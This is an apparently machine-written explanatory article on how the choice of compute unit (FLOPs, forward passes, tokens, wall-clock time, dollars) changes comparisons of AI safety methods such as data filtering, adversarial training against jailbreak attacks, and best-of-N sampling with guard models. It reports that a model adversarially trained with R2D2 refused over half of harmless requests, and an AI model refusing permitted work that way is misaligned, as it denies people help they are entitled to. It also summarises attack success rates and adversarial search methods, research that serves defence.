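# Choosing the unit of compute when AI safety methods are compared at equal cost

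## What it means to match safety methods on compute

In a matched comparison, AI safety researchers give a safety method and a rival method the same amount of a declared resource. A safety method is any technique for making an AI system less likely to cause harm, such as removing dangerous text from a model's training data. The resource is usually compute, the calculation that chips carry out to train or run a model. The unit of matching is the quantity that the researchers hold equal. Most of the methods at issue apply to large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

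Researchers match compute because many methods that improve a model also use more compute, and more compute often improves results by itself. They can measure compute in several units, including arithmetic operations, seconds and dollars. Two methods that are equal in one unit can differ severalfold in another, and the choice of unit can determine which method looks better.

### Why the rival needs the same resources

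In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) measured how much a model's accuracy improves from writing more text alone. The baseline was majority voting, which means asking the model the same question several times and keeping the most common answer. On 150 grade-school mathematics problems, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters got 70.1% right with one answer per question and 80.9% with sixteen. The text it wrote per question rose from 297 tokens to 4,749. So if another method makes this model write sixteen times as much, only a gain beyond those nearly eleven points can be credited to the method's own idea.

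Mirzaei compared seven prompting methods, including self-criticism and debate between copies of the model, with majority voting at the same number of generated tokens. No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. With 150 questions, each test could typically detect only differences of at least five or six points, so it may have missed a small real gain.

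Debate shows most clearly how a test can mislead when it doesn't match compute. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalyzes results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. In each debate, five copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise. A single copy averaged 67.0% and the debate 71.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points, but a majority vote over the five copies' initial answers averaged 74.7%. The debate includes generating those initial answers, so it uses more compute than the vote, and the added discussion lowered accuracy by about three points. Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 cases in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer, and in 53 of them the lead disappeared once the single model could also draw several samples. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports the same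 pattern for a pool of 23 models. Debate gained 3.3 to 6.6 points over a single answer on three tasks, but a majority vote over nine independent samples eliminated the advantage.

These tests score exam answers rather than safety, but there is some evidence that the same confound applies to safety. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two OpenAI reasoning models think for longer before answering, without training them against the attacks in the test or telling them what kind of attack to expect. In many settings the share of successful attacks fell towards zero. So a defence that happens to lengthen a model's reasoning could look effective even if nothing else about it helped.

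More inference compute does not always make a model more robust. Zaremba and colleagues found that longer thinking did not reliably stop attackers who could exploit ambiguity in the rules the model was supposed to follow. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) also found gains in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made the models less robust when attackers could read it. Because the effect varies, readers can't subtract a standard allowance for extra compute from a published result, and someone has to run the rival method with the same resources.

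### Where safety methods spend compute

Some methods use their compute before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models. A keyword search flagged suspect documents, and a small classifier then reviewed them. The most thorough version of the filtering took about 2.6 × 10^20 arithmetic operations, or 0.83% of the compute used to train one model.

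Adversarial training spends during training itself. Ordinary training adjusts a model f to make its average error small. Adversarial training first searches for the change to each input that makes the model fail worst, and then trains on that. In the notation of Zaremba and colleagues, the goal is

min over f of E[ max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y) ],

where x is an input, y the correct output, L the error, and T the set of changes an attacker may make. The inner maximum is the expensive part, since the search runs again at every step. O'Brien and colleagues used a variant that disturbs the model's internal activations in place of its inputs, with four steps of search for each training step. A tally of training steps alone would leave those searches out.

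Other methods are applied only when the model is queried. The simplest is to sample several answers and choose the safest. This is a form of best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N candidate responses and a second model, trained to predict how good a response is, picks the one with the highest score (Sriraman and Block, 2026, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*). *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) applies a similar selection rule to models that had already had safety training, and reports safer behaviour across 42 model configurations. Those gains are relative to a single sample, so they do not show whether another use of the same compute would have done better.

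Filtering and adversarial training use compute once, however much people use the model, while best-of-N uses extra compute on every query. Which kind of method uses less compute in total depends on how many queries the model will answer. The number of queries at which the totals are equal is the break-even volume.

### The six units

A FLOP is one floating-point addition or multiplication, the basic arithmetic step of a neural network. The plural, FLOPs, is a count of these steps, not a speed. Researchers can calculate the count from a model's design without knowing the hardware, so it is convenient for comparing work from different laboratories. However, Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022) point out in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* that it has no formal universal definition. The count also excludes the time that chips spend fetching data from memory.

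Training tokens measure the amount of text a model trains on. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens, 550 billion. The filtered runs repeated a little text to replace what the filter had removed.

A forward pass is one run of the model on an input to get its output. In training, a backward pass then uses that output to compute how each parameter should change. A language model takes one forward pass to generate each token. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) gives this as one reason for measuring cost in generated tokens, and another is that each token is billed as one unit.

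A sample is one complete response drawn from a model. A one-line refusal and a ten-page chain of reasoning both count as one.

Wall-clock time is the real time that passes while the work runs. For a deployed model, it is measured as latency, the time until one answer is ready, and throughput, the number of answers or tokens produced per second. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that processes a batch of 100 inputs in one second. Its throughput is 100 inputs per second, but its latency is still one second. Both depend on the hardware and on how well the software is written.

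The dollar cost is the amount somebody pays. For training, it is usually estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the hours they run and the hourly rental price per chip. For queries, it is often based on a price per token.

The biology filter's compute overhead depends on the unit used to measure it. The filter adds no overhead in training tokens and 0.83% in FLOPs, and the filtering run used 80 high-end GPUs for about a day and a half.

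### A constructed example

Suppose a developer has two ways to get safer answers from a model with 8 billion parameters. The model can answer once, reasoning over 2,000 tokens, or it can draw four 600-token samples in parallel and keep the safest. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the compute and time needed to read the question and choose among the samples. They assume about two FLOPs per parameter for each generated token, and hardware that can run four streams at once, each at 50 tokens a second.

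| Unit | One answer of 2,000 tokens | Four samples of 600 tokens | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 1 | 4 | One answer |
| Forward passes, one per generated token | 2,000 | 2,400 | One answer |
| FLOPs for generation | about 3.2 × 10^13 | about 3.8 × 10^13 | One answer |
| Wall-clock time | 40 seconds | 12 seconds | Four samples |

Neither method trains anything, so counting training tokens does not separate them. Either could cost more in dollars, depending on how the compute is billed. A customer who pays per generated token pays 20% more for the four samples, while a laboratory that rents the whole machine by the hour, and has nothing else to run on it, pays for 12 seconds instead of 40.

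The disagreement matters because the unit determines how much compute each method may use. If the single long answer sets the budget and the researcher matches on FLOPs, the sampling method can draw only three samples. If the researcher matches on time instead, it can run three rounds of four, or twelve samples in 36 seconds. Choosing the safest of twelve samples instead of three may well turn a loss for the sampling method into a win.

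The 12-second wait depends on all four samples having the same length. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) notes that the longest of a set of parallel generations determines the set's latency. If one of the four ran to 1,500 tokens, the wait would be 30 seconds.

In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, either extending a single chain of reasoning or voting over parallel samples. The single chain used tokens more efficiently, but when they set the budget in latency, the parallel samples could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster.

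How much two units disagree depends on the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranks 14 models by efficiency, first by the tokens they visibly generate and then by other resources they use. On grade-school problems, counting total tokens instead hardly changed the order (a rank correlation of 0.987, where 1 means an identical order), but counting elapsed seconds lowered the correlation to 0.270. On a logic benchmark, the correlation for elapsed seconds was 0.899, so the token ranking there was close to the ranking by time.

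### "The Efficiency Misnomer"

Engineers who design image-recognition networks met the problem early. *ShuffleNet V2* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) showed that networks with similar numbers of floating-point operations (FLOPs) can run at different speeds, and advised designers to measure speed on the device they mean to use. A year later, *Green AI* (2019) still recommended that researchers report FLOPs as the concrete measure. Dehghani and colleagues at Google Research later stated the problem in general form and named it. They argued that no single measure of cost is sufficient, and that researchers who report only the favourable ones can misrepresent a model's efficiency, perhaps without knowing it.

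Their main example compares three versions of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. A standard transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters. A Universal Transformer uses the same parameters at every layer, so it has few parameters but does no less arithmetic. A Switch Transformer has many alternative blocks and sends each input through only a small part of them, so it has many parameters but does little arithmetic per input. When quality is plotted against parameter count, the Universal Transformer does well for its size and the Switch Transformer does less well. When quality is plotted against FLOPs or throughput, the Switch Transformer does very well, and the Universal Transformer loses its advantage on FLOPs.

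The reversal also occurs with more ordinary designs. Dehghani and colleagues enlarged a standard image transformer in two ways, by adding layers and by making the layers wider. A deep version with 48 layers and a wide version with 12 needed almost the same FLOPs per image (4.43 and 4.44 billion), and the deep one scored higher on a standard image benchmark, 61.8% against 58.3%. But layers have to run one after another, and the deep model took 0.64 milliseconds per image where the wide one took 0.35. Deep versions with 24 and 32 layers took 0.32 and 0.43 milliseconds and scored 55.7% and 58.8%. A straight line between those two puts a deep model at about 56.5% for 0.35 milliseconds, so the wide model scores higher at equal time.

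These timings come from chips that are several years old, but the effect persists on faster hardware. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, used a more powerful graphics processor to repeat an earlier study of image-network layers. Layers with equal FLOPs still took unequal time, and the earlier study's proposed formula for correcting the difference generally underestimated the running times.

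Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting every available cost measure and plotting results against each. A few researchers in fields close to safety do something similar. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tests a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into separate features, and compares it with competing tools twice, once at equal FLOPs and once at equal numbers of features.

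Later sections show that safety methods from 2025 and 2026 can also be equal in one unit of compute and unequal in another. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), for instance, a model learning to write code is trained alongside a second model, the auditor. The paper compares this method with training the first model alone. Both use 150 training updates per round, which the joint method splits evenly between its two models. According to the paper, the auditor's extra text and the additional test runs of the code still increase wall-clock time and the cost of running the models.

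## Listing everything each method spends

Before choosing a unit, a researcher needs a table of everything each method uses, by stage and by unit. No choice of unit can correct for something the table omits. For example, if two methods get equal FLOPs but one also calls a second model that nobody counted, the comparison is unequal.

*Selection Is Not Learning* (2026) itemizes the compute used by a method that trains several branches of a model and screens the results. On a scale where ordinary training uses 100 units, the method uses 123.7. Generating tasks and optimizing the models account for 95 of these, and seven smaller items, such as screening (4.8) and a final confirmation (6.4), account for the other 28.7. A researcher could easily dismiss any one of the seven, but together they make up almost a quarter of the total.

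### What belongs in the ledger

The first lines cover data. If a method trains on model-written examples, its total includes the compute used to generate all of them, even those the researcher discards. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the EU's AI Act apply the same rule to developers, so if a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count.

Training a judge, meaning a model that scores or selects outputs, uses compute before the training run starts. To build a judge that checks mathematical solutions, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, had a model write solutions to training problems, had GPT-4o write checks of those solutions, and threw away the checks that reached the wrong verdict. Each of these steps needs its own line in the list of compute used.

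Adversarial training needs a separate line for its attack search, because a search can use far more compute than the training it supplies with data. This was true of AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned Go by playing against itself. An external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre estimates that the search used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOPs per move and the training on that move about 10^11, so the search took more than 99% of the compute.

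The next items to list are the training run itself, hyperparameter tuning (trying out settings such as the learning rate) and failed runs. *RubricEM* (2026) reports 10,368 GPU-hours for its main run. For each batch of 32 questions, it also reports 32 judge calls to write scoring rubrics and 256 to score eight attempts at every question. The paper notes that its accounting does not fully cover rejected attempts, retries and search.

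After deployment, each query may need extra prompt tokens (such as safety instructions placed before the user's question), extra samples and judge calls. Compute used at this stage also includes preparatory steps. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) examines a study by Snell and colleagues of a method that adapts its strategy to the difficulty of each question. The method matches the accuracy of best-of-N sampling with up to four times less compute. But estimating the difficulty took 2,048 samples per question, eight times the largest search budget in the study, and Snell and colleagues state that they did not count these samples in the method's compute.

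Emadi advises researchers to mark a missing figure as "unknown" or "excluded", so that nobody reads a blank as zero. He also separates what a method is allowed to use from what it actually uses, since a method with a limit of sixteen samples might usually stop after three.

### How much a judge costs

Published comparisons disagree about whether the judge's compute is significant. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) leaves verification out of its compute formula as negligible, while *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) counts calls to the verifier as the largest use of compute. Either choice can be right, depending on how large the judge is, how much text it generates and how often the method calls it.

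*Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) argues that a judge that reads each answer once uses little compute compared with generation, even if the judge is the larger model. This depends on the generator reprocessing the whole text for every new token. Deployed systems normally store intermediate results instead, so reading a token takes a model about as many FLOPs as writing one. A judge with an eighth of the generator's parameters therefore adds roughly an eighth to the FLOPs, and a judge of equal size roughly doubles them.

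Even a small judge can use a lot of compute if it is called often. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) defended an 8-billion-parameter model against an attack that forces its answer to begin with compliant words, using a 1-billion-parameter guard model to score the output. Best-of-N sampling calls the guard once per finished answer, while tree search calls it repeatedly during generation to choose between continuations. At about 90 trillion FLOPs, the attack succeeded around 50% of the time against best-of-N and 70% to 80% of the time against two kinds of tree search. The test used a tenth of a benchmark and answers of at most 32 tokens, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the tree searches did consistently worse at the compute levels tested.

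A judge that writes out its reasoning costs more still. Singhi and colleagues compared majority voting with a judge that writes several checks of each solution. Their cost formula is

C = S(1 + λV),

where S is the number of solutions, V the number of checks per solution, and λ the length of a check relative to a solution. With 32 checks, each twice as long as the solution, one checked solution costs as much as 65 unchecked ones. When Singhi and colleagues counted only solutions, the judge matched voting with four times fewer. When they counted the checks as well, the judge needed eight times more compute than voting to reach the same accuracy. It did pull ahead at larger budgets, by 3.8 points over the best result from voting, for 128 times the compute.

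Majority voting picks an answer without spending compute on a judge. In tests on video questions, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that no verifier beat voting where voting alone was right more than about 87% of the time. Safety researchers often can't use majority voting because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, safety questions are typically open-ended and have no fixed answer to count votes for.

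### Accounting rules written for regulation

The most developed rules for counting compute come from AI regulation. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs has high-impact capabilities, and places extra duties on its developer. Developers and regulators therefore need to agree on what to count, but they have not yet done so.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles:

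1. Count everything the project spends.
2. Exempt open resources that the developer obtained for free.
3. Exempt work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates.
5. Require itemized reports.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the rules regularly.

The first principle is meant to close loopholes. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of under $6 million excluded the cost of training the teacher model it learned from.

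The Frontier Model Forum is an association of large AI companies. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute advises developers to count every numerical operation equally, whatever its precision (the number of bits used to store each number). It also advises them to leave out discarded branches and calculations that they repeat only to save memory. Casper and colleagues object that these exclusions would let developers omit substantial parts of their work.

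In an essay written with Google DeepMind staff, the research group Epoch AI criticizes the usual method of adding up pre-training and post-training compute. The sum misses compute used for teacher models, synthetic data and reward models. Generating synthetic data for phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which the essay calls an extreme case. Epoch AI acknowledges that its published estimates use the same narrow sum.

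| Item | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Joint Research Centre study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and discarded runs | Count | Leave out discarded branches | Leave out if only people learned from them | Leave out |
| Training a reward or teacher model | Count, unless free and open | No specific rule | Leave out | Leave out if frozen, but count its use |
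| Discarded synthetic examples | Count | No specific rule | Count, unless the data are public | Leave out, with reservations |
| Work done only for safety | May leave out | No specific rule | Leave out evaluations and red-teaming | No exemption for safety training |

These rules use compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, while a researcher comparing methods wants to know how much compute each one uses. Both purposes benefit from itemized reports, documented estimates, and counting the compute the developer actually used.

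The safety exemption does not suit comparisons of safety methods, because it would leave out the compute being compared. Casper and colleagues included it so that accounting rules would not discourage developers from reducing risks, and one of their examples is filtering abusive material out of training data. Under the same exemption, the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues would be counted as using no compute. The Joint Research Centre study opposes such an exemption even in regulation, because safety techniques can also make a model more capable.

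The Forum treats a chat model and an independently trained safety filter as two models and reports the compute of each separately. This is also unsuitable for a research ledger, which should include the compute of both because anyone who deploys the filter runs both models on every query.

The permitted errors are also too large. The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, and the European Commission accepts an error of 30%. Errors of this size could hide the whole difference between two methods in a matched comparison, though they make sense for legal thresholds, where the differences that matter are often tenfold.

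Counting all operations alike works when both methods use the same numerical precision. If they don't, the list should also include the precision each method uses, because halving it typically lets a chip perform twice as many operations per second.

### Models that already exist

Whether to count the compute used to build an existing reward model or guard model depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Marginal compute is what a method adds to a system already in place, while full compute is what it would take to build everything from scratch.

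The compute a method needs can depend heavily on whether the model it builds on already exists. DistilBERT is a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. According to Epoch AI, training it took 3% of the compute that had gone into BERT. Somebody who already has BERT therefore needs only that 3%, while somebody starting from nothing needs at least 103%.

The extra compute a method needs also depends on what the system already does. *VERDICT* (2026) describes a method that draws three candidate answers and checks their reasoning step by step, which takes 3.80 times the compute of generating one answer. The candidates account for 3.0 of this and the checking for 0.80. A developer who already draws three candidates and picks one at random would therefore use 0.80 more and gain 3.28 points of accuracy, while one who currently generates a single answer would use 2.80 more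 and gain 3.84 points.

Casper and colleagues give two reasons for counting a free, open model as zero compute: everybody can already use it, and the compute used to train it is often impossible to find out. But developers could publish their own components to avoid counting them, so Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months. Emadi accepts both excluding past training and including it. It is a sunk cost for someone deciding what to deploy, but it belongs in an end-to-end comparison of technologies, and a study can report the two separately.

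In most research comparisons, researchers can reasonably leave out the compute used to train a judge that anyone can download, as long as they count the compute for every call to it and let the rival method use it too. If they trained the judge for their own method, they should count the training compute even if they later released the judge.

### Tuning, evaluation and human work

Exploration can cost several times more than the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. These figures show that the cost of the last run is a poor guide to what a result cost, but they don't measure the tuning of any single method, because the remainder includes basic research and unreleased models.

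Later users can copy the tuned settings without repeating the search, which is a reason to leave tuning out. But a new model or dataset may need new settings, and users would then have to repeat some of the search. Listing tuning on a separate line lets readers include it or not.

A new method and its rival should get comparable amounts of compute for tuning. A researcher who tries twenty versions of the new method and one version of the rival is partly measuring the effect of the extra attempts. Matching the number of attempts is not always enough because, as Emadi notes, equal numbers of configurations can take different amounts of compute. Using published settings for an established rival can save compute, but the researcher should check that they suit the model being tested.

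It is harder to decide whether to count evaluation. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) fixes the total number of model calls and includes those that grade the final reports, so grading more reports leaves a method fewer calls for generating them. The European Commission does not count evaluations, but Casper and colleagues do, because developers use the results to decide what to retrain.

One workable rule is to count evaluation as part of the method only if it changes what the user receives, as it does when a judge picks the answer or a test decides which version of the model to deploy. This excludes grading used only to report results. The same attack software can count as attack search, and so as part of the method, when it supplies training examples, but as evaluation when it tests the finished model.

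A FLOP count leaves out human labour. Casper and colleagues also exclude it from their definition of development, but they observe that human-written data is expensive and "computationally free", which is one reason they want separate limits on cost and compute. If a method relies on paid experts to find attacks by hand, the ledger will show close to zero FLOPs for its search. The ledger needs a column for hours or dollars, or the method will seem to use fewer resources than an automated search that does the same job.

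### Two constructed ledgers

Suppose a developer wants to make an 8-billion-parameter chat model safer and expects 500,000 queries. One option is adversarial training on 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each, with ten search steps per example. The other is to draw four 500-token samples for every query and use a downloaded 1-billion-parameter guard model to pick the safest.

The numbers are invented. They are based on two FLOPs per parameter for each input or output token, four for each token in a search step (which leaves the model's weights unchanged) and six for each token in training. The table leaves out the compute for the one answer per query that the developer would generate anyway.

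| Ledger line | Adversarial training (10^18 FLOPs) | Best of four (10^18 FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing examples: 200,000 drafts, half kept | 1.6 | – |
| Training the judge | – | Excluded |
| Attack search | 16.0 | – |
| Training run | 2.4 | – |
| Tuning: two trial runs at a tenth of the scale, or eight samples for each of 2,000 requests | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Extra prompt tokens | – | – |
| Three extra samples per query | – | 12.0 |
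| Four judge calls per query, each reading 1,000 tokens | – | 4.0 |
| **Total** | **23.7** | **16.2** |
| Human work | 50 hours checking examples | 5 hours |

With every line filled in except the judge's training, best-of-four sampling uses less compute than adversarial training at this number of queries. If the researcher forgets to count the attack search, the total for adversarial training falls to 7.7, and it appears to use less than half as much compute as best-of-four sampling.

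Leaving out the judge calls can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the developer replaces the small guard with an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes a 500-token assessment of each sample. The judge calls now use 48 units instead of 4, and the total for best-of-four rises to about 60.5, well above adversarial training. Without the judge calls, the total would be about 12.5, and best-of-four would wrongly appear to use less compute than adversarial training.

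The excluded line could matter too. By Emadi's test for omitted compute, the ranking holds as long as the lower-compute method's omissions exceed its rival's by no more than the reported saving. In the original table, the saving is 7.5 × 10^18 FLOPs. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, that is enough to fine-tune the small guard on about 1.25 billion tokens. If turning an existing language model into the guard took less than that, best-of-four still uses less compute. But if the researcher also counts pre-training the guard on, say, a trillion tokens, the added compute is about 800 times the saving, and adversarial training uses far less.

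## Matching on FLOPs or on forward passes

The constructed ledgers above used two, four or six FLOPs per parameter for each token. These rates come from a standard approximation for converting a record of passes into a count of arithmetic operations. Passes are easier to count than FLOPs, and some papers on safety training report only passes. When the gap between two methods is large, the same method usually uses less compute in either unit, but the gap can be several times larger in one unit than in the other. The ranking can also depend on the unit when the models differ in size.

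### The counting rules

Let N be the number of parameters in a model and D the number of tokens it processes. In a forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by a value that depends on the token and adds the product to a running sum. These two operations per parameter per token add up to about 2ND FLOPs.

A full backward pass makes two calculations of the same size. The first finds how the error would change with each layer's inputs, which lets the pass continue to the previous layer. The second finds how the error would change with each parameter. Together they take about 4ND FLOPs. *Transformer math*, a guide from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, also gives 2ND for the forward pass and 4ND for the backward pass, for a training total of 6ND.

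The attack search in adversarial training leaves the parameters alone, so it needs only the first of the two backward calculations.

| Operation | Approximate FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2ND |
| Backward pass for input gradients only | 2ND |
| Full backward pass | 4ND |
| One gradient step of an attack search | 4ND |
| One training step on all parameters | 6ND |

The variant that O'Brien and colleagues used takes four search steps per training step, so the search can add as much as 16ND to a training step of 6ND.

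### What the rules leave out

The rules leave out attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with the others in its context. The work attention takes grows with the square of the text's length. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide from the developers of the numerical computing library JAX, gives a formula for the ratio of this work to the rest. For a transformer of typical proportions, it simplifies to the context length divided by eight times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). At a width of 4,096, attention adds under 2% for a 512-token text. At about 33,000 tokens it equals everything else, so 6ND counts only half the work. The omission hardly affects comparisons on short texts, but it favours a method that makes the model reason at great length.

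For a sparse model such as the Switch Transformer, N should include only the parameters used for each token. If a model has 100 billion parameters and uses 10 billion for each token, setting N to 100 billion overstates the FLOPs tenfold.

The rules also give the same count at every numerical precision. CAT, an adversarial training method discussed below, normally stores the underlying model at four bits per parameter, and its FLOP count would be the same at sixteen bits.

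Finally, D should include only the tokens that the model processes. If a search changes the end of a prompt, the model can reuse stored results for everything before it, but a change at the beginning forces the model to recompute the rest. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested attacks at the start of a prompt only once because this recomputation required so much more compute. A count of forward passes misses the difference, since a run over 20 new tokens and a run over 500 each count as one pass.

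### Why training fewer parameters saves little

Many safety methods now freeze the original model and train only a small add-on. The most common add-on is LoRA, which places small trainable matrices beside the frozen ones. These matrices often amount to less than 1% of the parameters, but compute does not fall in proportion.

LoRA uses about a third less compute than full training. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, the full forward pass takes about 2ND FLOPs, and backpropagating the error through the frozen layers to the add-ons takes nearly another 2ND. LoRA skips only the gradients for the frozen parameters, so training takes about 4ND instead of 6ND. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* likewise puts LoRA at about 67% of the compute of full training.

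The add-on's position affects compute more than its size does. If it sits at a single layer, the backward pass can stop there, so placing it at a late layer saves more compute than placing it at an early one, though it may also protect the model less.

### Discrete and continuous adversarial training

An older comparison shows how much a method's advantage can depend on the unit. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) compares two ways of finding attacks to train on. R2D2, the established method, searches for text to add to a harmful request. Text can change only in whole tokens, so the search has to run the model on hundreds of candidates at every step. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) makes small changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the model. The gradient shows which changes to make, so each step needs only one forward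 and one backward pass.

For one adversarial example, R2D2 used 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes, and CAT used 10 of each. The paper also gives the total passes for each run, the number of weight updates, and the seconds per update on one A100 GPU. These figures give five different ratios between the two methods.

| Quantity compared | R2D2 | CAT | R2D2 divided by CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 128.5 |
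| The same, with backward passes counted double | 2,575 | 30 | about 86 |
| Passes over the whole run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | about 708 |
| Seconds per weight update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | about 490 |
| Seconds over the whole run | 3,135,600 | 2,496 | about 1,256 |

CAT uses far less compute in every row, but its advantage varies almost fifteenfold. In the last row, CAT takes 42 minutes on a single processor, compared with 36 days for the other method.

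The first two rows differ only in the number of FLOPs assumed for a backward pass. The search needs only input gradients, so a backward pass takes about as many FLOPs as a forward pass. That makes 128.5 the better estimate if the texts are equally long.

The ratio for the whole run is larger because the two runs also followed different schedules. R2D2 made 2,000 weight updates and attacked 32 harmful examples in each, while CAT made 780 updates and attacked eight in each. Ordinary training passes reduce the ratio, since they make up nearly half of CAT's total and under 1% of R2D2's. If CAT had followed R2D2's schedule, it would have used 1,216 passes per update by the paper's formula, compared with R2D2's 82,816, a ratio of about 68.

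The ratio of 708 describes the compute used to produce these two particular models. For someone choosing a search method when the training schedule is already fixed, the expected ratio is closer to 68.

Xhonneux and colleagues report that R2D2 takes 299 times more compute. That figure compares R2D2 with CAPO, their other variant, which attacks every example in its batches and used 552,960 passes in total. The figure is correct, but a reader could easily mistake it for a comparison with CAT.

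The timings are less reliable than the pass counts. The paper gives 3.2 seconds per update for both CAT and CAPO, although CAPO makes 1,536 passes per update and CAT makes 300. CAPO's published settings cut texts at 128 tokens instead of 256. That might halve the work per pass, but it can't offset a fivefold difference in the number of passes. The processor may have run more efficiently on larger batches, or one of the timings may be wrong.

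None of these ratios compares the methods at equal robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues tested two related 7-billion-parameter models, one trained with R2D2 and the other with CAT, on 40 harmful requests each. An attack that searches for text to append to the request never succeeded against the R2D2 model and succeeded 5% of the time against the CAT model. An attack that rewrites the request in natural language succeeded 60% of the time against the R2D2 model according to the results table (40% according to the text) and 10% of the time against the CAT model. The R2D2 model also refused more than half of a set of harmless requests, while the CAT model answered 99% of them. CAT used less compute without a clear loss of robustness, but R2D2 was slightly more robust to the kind of attack it trains on.

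### A recount in FLOPs

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts FLOPs for the same two methods and two others. The experiments trained three language models to classify whether a film review is positive, then measured how often added text could change a correct answer. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's activations at a middle layer. LAT-ReFT, the paper's own version, needs less compute because it freezes the model and trains only a small add-on at one layer.

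The table lists FLOPs per training step, where a step is one 512-token example. The last two columns show the share of attacks that succeeded, first for gradient-guided search and then for random text.

| Model | Method | Parameters trained | 10^12 FLOPs per step | Guided attack | Random attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | R2D2 | 100% | 3,750.4 | 58% | 8% |
| | CAT | 0.56% | 184.5 | 8% | 1% |
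| | LAT | 100% | 167.0 | 2% | 0% |
| | LAT-ReFT | 0.0066% | 139.8 | 15% | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | R2D2 | 100% | 331.2 | 35% | 7% |
| | CAT | 0.96% | 75.9 | 35% | 3% |
| | LAT | 100% | 66.4 | 10% | 6% |
| | LAT-ReFT | 0.0085% | 39.2 | 26% | 38% |
| Pythia-1.4B | R2D2 | 100% | 161.7 | 19% | 5% |
| | CAT | 0.95% | 32.2 | 19% | 4% |
| | LAT | 100% | 28.6 | 14% | 1% |
| | LAT-ReFT | 0.0203% | 19.6 | 33% | 14% |

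R2D2 still takes the most compute, but it now uses only about 20 times as many FLOPs as CAT on the largest model, and four to five times as many on the other two. The gap is smaller mainly because He and colleagues used a version of R2D2 from Howe and colleagues that keeps a pool of attacked examples and trains on them repeatedly, so each search serves many training steps. This version also tries 128 candidates per search step instead of 512.

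Even in this version, R2D2 uses nearly all of its compute on the search. Training takes under 3% of the total for every model, according to He and colleagues. For Llama, with 7.5 billion parameters and 512 tokens, the 6ND rule gives about 23 × 10^12 FLOPs for the training part of a step, or 0.6% of the total.

The gap depends noticeably on how researchers count backward passes. Howe and colleagues count 4ND for every backward pass, including those in the search, for which He and colleagues count 2ND. Using 4ND would raise CAT's total by about 40%, since half of its search passes run backward. It would hardly change R2D2's total, because R2D2 makes one backward pass for every 128 candidates. The ratio on Llama would fall from about 20 to about 14. Two papers' FLOP counts are therefore comparable only if both use the same counting rules.

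On film reviews, R2D2's extra FLOPs did not make the models more robust. R2D2 did no better than CAT against the guided attack on any of the three models, and worse than LAT on all of them. Each figure comes from about 100 examples, so differences of a few points mean little. He and colleagues also limited R2D2 to four to seven rounds of training to save compute, and they note that more rounds might improve it.

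R2D2 did much better on a task with very short inputs, in which the Pythia model checks whether two passwords match. The guided attack succeeded 4% of the time against R2D2 and 88% against LAT. A developer with that task would have good reason to use R2D2's search despite the large amount of compute it requires.

### When training fewer parameters costs more

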